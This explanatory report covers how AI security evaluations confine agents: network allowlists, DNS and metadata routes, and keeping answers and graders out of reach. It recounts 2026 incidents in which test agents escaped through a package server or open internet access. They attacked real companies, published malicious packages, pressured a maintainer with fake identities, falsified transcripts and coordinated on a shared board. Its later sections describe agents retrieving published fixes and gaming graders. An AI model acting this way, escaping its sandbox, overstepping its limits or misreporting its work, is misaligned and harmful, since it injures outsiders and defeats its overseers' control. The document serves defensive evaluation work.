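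In *Permission Denied*, the proxy listens on the sandbox's loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. A firewall rule rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that doesn't go through the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts. This works as long as the agent stays within that account. But an exploit agent may have root in its workspace, and root can usually switch accounts or rewrite firewall rules on the same system.

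An agent with root inside the sandbox can change its own network settings, so for exploit tasks the limit should be outside the sandbox, where those changes don't affect it. In the Beam system, a separate component for each sandbox receives the sandbox's network packets and forwards only the traffic that the policy allows. The component uses gVisor's network code, but it works the same way whether the sandbox is gVisor or a microVM.

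This protection doesn't have to slow the agent down. Houlamy and colleagues compared 180 tasks under SplitBench and in the tasks' original setup. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the median attempt took 157 seconds under SplitBench and 152 seconds in the original setup. With GPT 6.1 Sol, it took 280 and 279 seconds, respectively. These coding tasks take minutes, and a build that downloads gigabytes through a proxy could behave differently.

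### Routes that a simple allowlist can miss

To connect to a domain, a program first gets the domain's numerical address from a name server. If the sandbox's name server forwards these lookups to the internet, data can leave in the requested name and return in the answer, even when the firewall blocks all other traffic. Evaluators can prevent this by letting the sandbox look up only internal names and leaving the proxy to look up permitted outside domains.

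The answers to these lookups also need checking, because a domain's owner decides which address it points to and could point a permitted name at a machine on the evaluators' internal network. SplitBench's proxy blocks a permitted name that resolves to an internal address. It also blocks an encrypted connection that names a different site from the one the agent asked the proxy for.

Another internal destination is the cloud metadata service, which a rented cloud machine can usually query at a fixed address to look up its own configuration. The service may also return temporary credentials for the cloud account. A rule that blocks only internet traffic can fail to block these requests because they never leave the provider's network. The Arctic-SWE sandboxes deny access to the metadata service by default. The machine should also have only the cloud permissions the run needs.

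Runs can also affect each other through a shared cache, which stores downloaded files for later runs to reuse. Beam shares one across its whole cluster, partly to reduce the load on outside services. If agents can write to a shared cache or mirror, one run could change the packages that another installs or leave messages, as agents did using a package server's shared credentials in OpenAI's evaluations. Agents should have read-only access, and the cache should check each package against a known checksum, a short code computed from the package's contents.

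A permitted service, such as a package server, extends the sandbox's reach to whatever that service can contact. Many package mirrors need their own internet connection because they fetch missing packages on request. An agent that takes control of such a mirror can use that connection, while only permitted traffic to the mirror passes through the sandbox's firewall. More specific firewall rules might block some attacks, but they wouldn't limit what the mirror can do once the agent controls it.

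Evaluators can cut a mirror's internet connection during the run if they fill the mirror in advance. A mirror that has to fetch packages on demand should have its own allowlist and hold no credentials that work elsewhere. Houlamy and colleagues also restrict SplitBench's relay and proxy. Firewall rules on the host machine stop both from reaching the host or any private address, even if an agent has taken them over. The relay and proxy can still reach the internet, so these rules protect the evaluators' own network better than they protect outside parties.

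### What benchmarks allow and disclose

Benchmarks differ both in what the agent can reach and in how much their papers say about it.

| Benchmark | Network access for the agent | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBench | No web search or external browsing tools | Setting on the agent's tools |
| ExploitGym | The internal network, Ubuntu and Python package servers, and downloads for building V8 | Proxy with an allowlist |
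| MobileCybench, app file only | The test phone and the app's own servers, with restricted outside access | Proxy |
| MobileCybench, with source code | The same systems plus the open internet | None on outside access |
| SplitBench | The model relay and any domains the task lists | Relay, proxy and host firewall |

The PatchBench setting controls which tools the agent can use, while the ExploitGym allowlist controls the container's network traffic. Disabling the search tool doesn't by itself stop a shell command from downloading a published fix. "No web access" could describe either restriction, so anyone comparing results needs to know both the tool settings and the traffic rules.

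In MobileCybench, an agent's network access depends on whether it receives the application's source code. Some agents get only an obfuscated app file, in which the names and structure are hard to read. All 13 applications are open source, so an agent with full internet access could download the readable version. In 15 of the 61 successful runs with only the app file, the agent tried to look up public source code or version tags, and a proxy blocked every attempt.

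Agents that receive the source code also get unrestricted internet access, so they can search for newer code and vulnerability reports. Four of the successful runs fetched a public security advisory, all of them for the file-storage app ownCloud. The share of tasks in which an agent succeeded at least once in two attempts rose from 28.8% without the source to 32.8% with it, but internet access may account for some of that increase. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in network access and do not treat the comparison as a controlled experiment. A third condition, with source code and a restricted network, would separate the effect of the source code from that of internet access.

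The results from Zhang and colleagues also show why it's worth recording the network setting for each run. Some tasks succeeded on only one of the two attempts. Most of these differences were ordinary variation, but they trace a minority to the setup, including a change in network mode. Without a record, a reader could mistake the effect of such a change for a difference in the model's ability.

*Permission Denied* discloses more than most papers by listing all 205 permitted domains. Wang and colleagues describe only the types of destination that ExploitGym permits, which is enough to understand the design but less useful for reproducing it exactly. A full list also lets readers check for services that host published fixes or accept uploads.

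### A network policy for an old C project

Suppose an agent has to patch a C library from about 2016. The build needs an old compiler and several old system packages, and its script downloads test files halfway through. The evaluators want the agent to be able to compile and debug the library without internet access.

Most of the setup can be done before the run. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of 920 tasks in which agents find, reproduce and patch vulnerabilities, supplies ready-made container images for every step of the evaluation. Many of its vulnerabilities date from much older environments, such as Ubuntu 16.04, where current agent programs need extra work to run. Keeping the agent's program outside the old container, as Inspect does, avoids this problem and means the container needs no network route to the model.

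The evaluators first build the library in a separate preparation container with internet access and log every download. *Avalon-M1*'s proxy has an audit mode for this purpose, which records what a policy would block without blocking it. The evaluators then put the packages, source archives and test files into the image and record their versions and checksums. They also add the debugger and other tools that the agent is likely to need, because it can't install them later.

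Next, the evaluators disconnect the network, rebuild the library from scratch with and without the developers' fix, and run its tests. Compilation can succeed even when something is missing, because some build scripts silently leave out a feature if they can't find a dependency. The evaluators should therefore compare the list of enabled features and the number of tests with those from the build made with network access.

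The agent runs in a fresh container made from the finished image. No program or open connection from the evaluators' preparation stage carries over, which keeps the network policy short.

| Traffic from the sandbox | Rule during the agent's run |
|---|---|
| Model calls | None needed, because the harness makes them outside |
| Package and test-file downloads | Deny, because the files are in the image |
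| Name lookups | Deny outside names |
| Cloud metadata, the host, other runs and private addresses | Deny |
| Everything else, over both IPv4 and IPv6 | Deny and log |

The last row mentions both IPv4 and IPv6 because a firewall may keep separate rules for each, so blocking one can leave the other open. For an exploit task, the evaluators would add one exception to allow traffic to the target's port on a private network.

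If some setup has to happen in the same sandbox, evaluators can start with a looser network policy and switch to a stricter one before the agent starts. *Avalon-M1*'s system switches policies with a call that returns only once the new policy is in force, so the agent's first command can't run under the old one. Evaluators should also close any connections left from setup, since some firewalls let existing connections continue after a rule changes.

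A short series of tests should confirm that the policy works before the agent runs its first command. *Permission Denied* uses three types. Direct tests try a forbidden operation. Adversarial tests try to get around the block, for example by connecting to a numerical address or an unusual port, or by starting another program. The third type checks that permitted operations still work, here compiling the library and running the proof-of-concept input. If a required test fails, the researchers discard the sandbox and start a new one, so the failure doesn't count against the agent.

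During the run, a blocked request should fail immediately. *Avalon-M1*'s proxy returns an error with the reason, so the agent doesn't wait for a download that will never start. If the log shows that agents keep requesting the same missing tool, the evaluators can add it to the image and repeat the runs for every model. Opening the network for only one model would make the results harder to compare.

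The grader can compile and test the patch in a separate container that has no network access. SplitBench tests finished work this way, so any code the agent hid in its patch can't contact anything outside the container when the tests run it.

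## How did agents under test reach real systems in 2026, and what did the teams change?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have each disclosed cases from the first seven months of 2026 in which AI agents taking security tests acted against computers and people outside those tests. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package server they were allowed to use. Anthropic's agents had an internet connection that nobody had meant to leave on. AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately.

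| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, except for packages from an internal server | Left on by mistake | Allowed |
| Delay before the evaluators noticed | 11 days | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents, about seven for a fourth | Up to three days |
| What ended the activity | Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI later stopped the runs | The runs ended without anyone stepping in | AISI contained it within about an hour of noticing |

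### A package server that became a way out

OpenAI ran each ExploitGym attempt in its own container, without direct internet access or the usual safety filters. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted inside its research network and connected to the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes the design as a balance between security and usefulness, based on the company's understanding of the threat at the time.

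Agents made Artifactory send requests to the internet for them, though the design assumed they could get only packages through it. They also used Artifactory as a message board to communicate between separate containers, which the design assumed they couldn't do.

On July 9, one agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. A stronger container boundary would not have blocked the route through Artifactory.

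METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

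METR's investigation had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Almost all the transcripts they reviewed date from July 7 or later, so the account of May and June relies on OpenAI's own statements. Those statements are easier to believe because they embarrass the company.

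Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public datasets. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used another person's account at an unnamed company to store files. Agents gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

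Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI missed to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down, and responders then found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, removed the shared credentials and restarted the security tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

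According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion three days later. The alert that led OpenAI to act came on July 19, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs that day. On July 20, it connected the runs to the Hugging Face attack, partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials.

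### An internet connection left on by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in the 141,006 runs reviewed. All three involved tests from Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run security evaluations. Each test asked the agent to break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve a flag.

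The machines were online because of a configuration error, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but the prompts told the agent that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Neither company noticed. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The most serious harm came from four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The agent had trouble reaching its fictional target, whose name matched a real company's web domain, and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

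In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

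Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic had missed the incident in its first search because it overlooked a set of transcripts from machines with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. The result is reassuring, though the wider search also relied on automated review.

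These delays are much longer than OpenAI's. The first three incidents date back as far as April, and Anthropic found them in late July. By July 30, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Someone checking the network logs or transcripts could have found these attacks much earlier.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour barely changed, and it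 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The internal research model continued the attack in most of the similar reruns, which suggests that it stopped in the original run partly by luck. Evaluators therefore can't rely on an agent to detect a failed network boundary and stop by itself.

### Internet access by design

AISI disabled some safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access in its test, according to Out-Law, a legal news service, so its case did not involve a faulty boundary. With the network open, keeping the agents on the intended target depended on how they interpreted the task and on AISI's monitoring.

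AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. In the worst sequence, the Spanish-language technology publication Diario TI reports, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers.

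Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the attempts failed and caused no known real-world harm. That is a better outcome than in the other two cases, but any maintainer who has to deal with invented people is still part of an experiment they didn't agree to.

The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems while monitoring the network, and it contained the incident within about an hour. This was the quickest detection of the three.

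### What the teams changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and at first denied all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes. It also required every workload there to run in a microVM, and later removed Artifactory from that environment completely. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible for the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release.

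The new rules address the route the agents used by barring high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. The only exception is a restricted service that supplies cached pages. Two sets of network controls enforce this, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI said in August that it required its strictest safeguards for all cyber-related work and that many workloads were still paused until they met the new standard.

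OpenAI also requires monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the requirement covers every evaluation that uses tools with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A severe alert pages researchers and security staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

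OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23 and had restarted them by August 31, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the post, Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

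When Anthropic tested its monitors on the recorded incidents, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A different set, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. This result is a good reason not to monitor reasoning alone, and OpenAI's monitors also read the models' actions. A rule that stops a run when it contacts an unlisted address would work whatever the model had written.

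Outside organisations that test unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to practices covering isolation, checks before a run and live monitoring. When Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July, it said Irregular was cooperating with its review and conducting its own investigation.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. This category is much broader than attacks on outside systems. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) said it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

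In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the move but doubts that six people can audit a company of this kind (quoted in Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Outside researchers may find problems that staff have missed, but they can't replace monitoring during each run.

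AISI published an update on October 1 about the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

### Checks before a run

Evaluators should check that blocked destinations cannot be reached, both from the agent's container and from every service the agent can access. Trying to open a public website from inside Irregular's test machines would have exposed the configuration error. The same test in OpenAI's containers could have given false reassurance, because their direct internet connection was blocked. Evaluators there would also have had to ask what an agent could reach if it took control of Artifactory.

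Anthropic now says that evaluators should check the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation. This is sensible because a small change elsewhere, such as a new network rule for another project, can reopen a route to real systems.

Evaluators need to check invented target names against the real internet. Domains ending in .test or .example are safe because they are reserved for such purposes, so no company can own them. If the scenario needs a more realistic name, the evaluators can register the domain themselves or confirm that nobody else has. They should also check the names of fictional software packages, because an agent with unexpected internet access could look for them on a public registry.

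The sandbox should contain no real credentials. Evaluators should search the container image, the environment variables and any shared cache for passwords and keys. Any credential a run needs should be temporary and work only for that run.

This check has limits, because an agent that reaches the internet may find credentials that the evaluators never had. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset.

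Anthropic also asks its partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. This matters because agents that couldn't succeed in the intended way looked for other ways. According to OpenAI's data, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

It is hard to check whether an exploit task is solvable, since only a working exploit fully proves that a bug is exploitable. Removing every unsolved task would also remove the hardest solvable ones, which are useful for measuring new models. Evaluators could instead let the agent report that a task seems broken and end the run without a penalty. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for doing this. The Opus 4.6 incident, in which the model tried to abort its task and couldn't, suggests that the harness needs to support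 it too.

The prompt should list the permitted targets and actions. Anthropic recommends telling the agent "You should not access the internet" rather than telling it that it has no access. If the agent is told it has no access and this is false, it may conclude that whatever it finds is part of the exercise. In Anthropic's reruns, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often after researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, but Mythos 5 was harder to deter.

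A final test is to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. Anthropic recommends doing this without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model escapes, it should stop and report it. Evaluators should repeat the test whenever they move to a more capable model, because a sandbox that held the older model may not hold the new one.

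### Checks during a run

Evaluators should log all outbound traffic, including traffic from package servers and other shared services. A log of the containers' own connections would have shown OpenAI's agents contacting only Artifactory, so tracing where their requests went next would have required Artifactory's log. Evaluators should also log the amount of data transferred, since unusual transfers alerted AISI.

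Logs must be kept where agents can't alter them. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it assessed contained small falsified parts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts may describe different records, but a separate network log would let investigators check the transcript in both cases.

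Someone must also have the authority to stop the run, and everyone involved should know who it is. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had already linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym, so they needed a rule requiring them to stop the run, not a faster alarm. Diario TI argues that the people who design a test should not be the only ones who decide whether it continues, because they want to see the model's maximum performance. This is a good argument for letting the security team decide.

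The decision also has to be quick. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one worker to controlling machines across several clusters in less than 13 hours, so an alert that nobody reads until the next working day could come too late. If nobody responds within a set time, the system should stop the run automatically. OpenAI says it is working towards this.

The stop command should also cover other runs of the same evaluation. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and methods, so stopping one would have left hundreds of others running with the same information. OpenAI is developing a tool to stop runs by task type, agent or workload.

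### Checks after a run

The evaluators should copy the logs to separate storage before destroying the sandbox. They should also clear or rebuild any shared service that the agents could write to, and replace all the credentials used in the run. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator control of the server. Destroying only the containers would not have removed the keys and code.

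If an agent has escaped or attacked an outside system, investigators may need the machine's disks as evidence. They can disconnect the machine and keep a copy of its disks in isolated storage, as OpenAI did with the data from the first compromised server.

A successful run leaves working exploits in both the transcript and the agent's files. Evaluators should encrypt both, give access only to the people who need them, and keep them out of shared folders and public results. Some runs also uncover flaws that nobody has fixed, which evaluators should report privately to the software's developers, as OpenAI did with JFrog on July 6, the day after it took the compromised server offline.

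Someone should review the transcripts and network logs promptly. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews afterward, on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Reviewing every run takes more work, but automated scans can narrow the review to runs that show signs of internet access.

### Should test networks be open or closed?

A closed network may make a model look less capable than it is, because a real attacker can search for information, rent servers and contact people, while the agent can do only what the evaluators have prepared for. An open network is more realistic, but the agent's actions could affect people who never agreed to take part.

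Diario TI, drawing on an article by Ava Callegari, argues for increasing agents' access in stages because neither full isolation nor unrestricted access is adequate. Agents would start on simulated networks, then move to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. Only exceptional tests would reach outside systems, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for any action that changes something.

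In most exploit and patching tasks, a closed network has little effect on the agent's score because the evaluators supply the target and can install the tools in advance. It would lower the score more in a test of whether an agent can research a company or deceive its employees, but such a test is also more likely to harm outsiders.

A simulated internet is a possible compromise. AISI reported on September 28 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The simulations showed this without exposing a real project to the attacks.

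Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident shows the weakness of this approach. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to behaviour on the real internet.

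Even so, a simulation is usually the better choice, because an open test that goes wrong harms people who had no say in it. If a closed test underestimates a model, the evaluators can report the score as a minimum and investigate further.

### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

Some commentators think the main problem was poor sandbox construction. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* argues that the incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. Its author is the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

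The article applies a published scoring system, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which rates seven layers of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A network limit scores 1 if the agent can ignore it, 2 if software enforces it but an operator could reconfigure it, and 4 if the sandbox has no network device. The author gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2 because a proxy was the only permitted exit. He gives its handling of credentials a 0 or 1. He could not score several other layers because the public descriptions were too vague.

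The author describes the proxy as a service running in the sandbox. OpenAI hosted Artifactory separately and let the sandboxes connect to it, but his criticism of relying on one exit still applies. He also notes that the scoring system doesn't cover what happens after containment fails, such as how quickly an alert reaches a person. This is a serious gap, given how many alerts OpenAI failed to act on.

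Other researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI's tests support the idea that the model's behaviour matters too. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and agent software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Evaluators could keep some of those instructions, but they would have to check whether this also lowers the score on the intended task.

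Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sharply criticizes OpenAI's response in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), which mainly assesses other people's arguments. He points out that a team saw the message board in May and did nothing, and that OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. On July 19, agents used a flaw of this kind to take over the machine running Artifactory. OpenAI could have avoided these ordinary security failures.

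But Green also describes the chain of previously unknown flaws that the agents used, and patching can't fix a flaw nobody knows about. He adds that agents are still getting out. In late September, OpenAI paused some training again after an agent used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot. He also mentions that Google's Gemini attacked some websites.

The argument about poor construction best fits Anthropic's incidents, which Anthropic believes would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The argument only partly fits OpenAI's incident. Removing Artifactory's internet connection would have closed the main route, and responders could have stopped the runs in June, but the agents also found flaws that OpenAI had no way to patch. AISI's agents never had to break out of anything, so a stronger container or virtual machine would have made no difference.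 AISI would have had to restrict the network or approve each of the agents' actions.

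## How are the answers and the grader kept out of the agent's reach?

A sandbox also has to protect the score, because an agent may find the published fix for a bug or tamper with the program that grades it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls finding the answer "solution contamination" and tricking the scorer "grader gaming". In December 2025, it reported examples of both from its own evaluations.

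Attempts to cheat are common in security tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on tasks where the agent has to find a flag. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, whether or not the attempt succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no model's cheating has inflated its published results.

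### Where the answer can be

| Place | How an agent gets the answer | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Public web | Finds the fix, a security advisory or a write-up | Blocking outside traffic, except that a permitted service may hold a copy |
| Version history in the repository | Reads the later change that fixed the bug | Removing later versions before the run |
| Leftover files in the container image | Opens a configuration file, build file or finished solution | Searching the image and deleting them |
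| Test files | Reads the expected results and writes code to match | Keeping the tests elsewhere until the agent has finished |
| The grader's own process | Reads the expected answer from the grader's memory | Running the grader outside the agent's container |
| The model's memory | Recalls a fix from its training data | Nothing in the sandbox |

CAISI found that GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs for Cybench, a set of tasks from past hacking competitions, and submitted the flags printed in them. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites a Scale AI test in which blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' scores by about 15%. In a general coding test, OpenAI's o3 used a package manager to install the latest version of the library it was supposed to repair, then read the corrected code.

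Version history is easy to overlook. Developers usually keep code in a git repository, which stores every saved version. If evaluators download today's repository and switch it back to an old version, the later versions remain in a hidden folder, and the agent can print them with one command.

Evaluators can prevent the agent from seeing later versions of the code by giving it only a snapshot. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can tell if a flaw in a software component is exploitable, provides only a snapshot and keeps the correct answers outside the container. However, a snapshot also leaves out old changes, which developers often read to understand why code looks the way it does. Deleting only the later versions keeps those changes available and makes the task more realistic.

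Answers and tests can also get into the image by accident. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns that an agent can generally read anything that evaluators copy into the image while building it. CAISI discovered that its agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a worse case, a task to repair Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The container held both the finished fix and the hidden tests. The agent ran those tests, checked its files against the finished version and submitted the developers' own patch.

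The simplest protection is to add secret material only after the agent has stopped. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, copies its scoring guide into the container at that point. It also ends any processes the agent left running, which could interfere with the grading.

### How much did looking up the fix raise scores?

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own model, Composer, tried to measure how often agents look up the answer on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of general coding tasks from real projects, not security work. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an auditing agent that read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" effort setting. The auditor saw the task and the record of each run, but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that Claude had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of the successful runs. Claude found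 the fix on the web in 57% of runs and in the repository's history in 9%.

Cursor then restricted both routes. It replaced each repository's history with a single starting version, restored the original history only for scoring, and limited network access to package registries. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus's score fell less than the audit might suggest. If 63% of its successes used a retrieved fix, those runs contributed about 55 percentage points to its score, but the score fell by only 14. Opus could apparently solve most of these bugs without retrieving the fix, but the runs in which it copied one don't show which bugs those are.

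Leakage can also change a ranking. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 79.15% in the standard setup, and GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting scored 79.00%. With the restrictions, Composer 2.5 fell to 71.60% and GPT-5.4 to 75.20%.

Cursor has a commercial interest in this result, because it compares its own model, Composer, with competitors' models and recommends private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench. But Composer lost more points on SWE-bench Pro than any other model in the study, which makes the result easier to believe.

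The size of the effect is less certain. Jain reports that the score of the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than 1 point. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that the same model's score fell by 6.87 points on SWE-bench Pro when the researchers removed only the later history. Different prompts may explain some of the gap. Cursor saw more attempts to find the fix when it told models to keep working without stopping. In the other study, a smaller model, Qwen3.6 27B, scored about 17% higher when the prompt told it to inspect an unsealed history.

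Security benchmarks built from public bugs have the same weakness, but Cursor's percentages may not apply to them, because memory-safety bugs in old C programs may have more or fewer published explanations than ordinary coding problems. Evaluators can measure the effect on their own tasks by running a sample with and without the restrictions.

### Grading an exploit

ExploitGym's flags are new and sit on a separate target, so a flag from a published walkthrough is useless, although the walkthrough's method might still help. The separate target also means agents gain nothing by editing their local copy of a vulnerable program to make it easier to attack. CAISI saw agents try this in other tests, where the edits had no effect on the real target.

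Some benchmarks check for an effect instead of a flag. In one CVE-Bench task, the agent had to send a request written to trap a server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was still responding, so it counted this as a success.

A flag is harder to obtain by such a shortcut, but it shows only that the agent broke in, not how. Wang and colleagues have their judge, the second agent, determine how from the exploit files, the bug's description and the record of the run.

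| Model | Flags captured | Successes after judging | Share of flags that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on the measure. It captured only 8% more flags but had 31% more successes by the stricter count. An agent that finds and exploits an easier bug has still shown real skill, so the number of flags may be more useful for judging how dangerous an agent is. The stricter count is better for comparing agents on the same bugs or judging how serious a particular bug is.

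Most of the judging was reliable. Two of the researchers independently examined 59 runs that had captured a flag and left out one that neither could decide. Of the remaining 58 runs, 30 had exploited the intended bug and 28 had exploited another. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the researchers on all 58, and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge counted an unrelated bug as the intended one.

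Except in the runs Anthropic conducted, both judges scored every captured flag. They agreed on 294 of 313, and people decided the other 19. The Mythos Preview runs had only the Claude judge, so its count of 157 successes may be slightly too high. If that judge wrongly accepts 2 in every 28 exploits of unrelated bugs, about five of the 157 shouldn't count. Two errors are too few for a firm estimate, but Mythos Preview would still be well ahead after a correction of this size.

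Evaluators could add a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment by rerunning the submitted exploit on a target where they have fixed only the intended bug. If the exploit still captures the flag, it must have used something else. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that it used the intended bug, because rebuilding a program can move its code in memory and break an exploit for unrelated reasons.

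### Grading a patch in a clean copy

To grade a patch, the grader has to run a program the agent has changed. If it does this in the agent's container, anything else the agent changed there can affect the result. Houlamy and colleagues describe a case from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in which an agent replaced a download tool. When the grader later used that tool, it installed a test program that always reported success.

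A stronger sandbox, such as a microVM, would not prevent this attack, because the agent uses only access that the benchmark gives it. Inspect's graders run outside the sandbox, but they typically run the tests in the container where the agent worked, so evaluators have to set up a clean container themselves.
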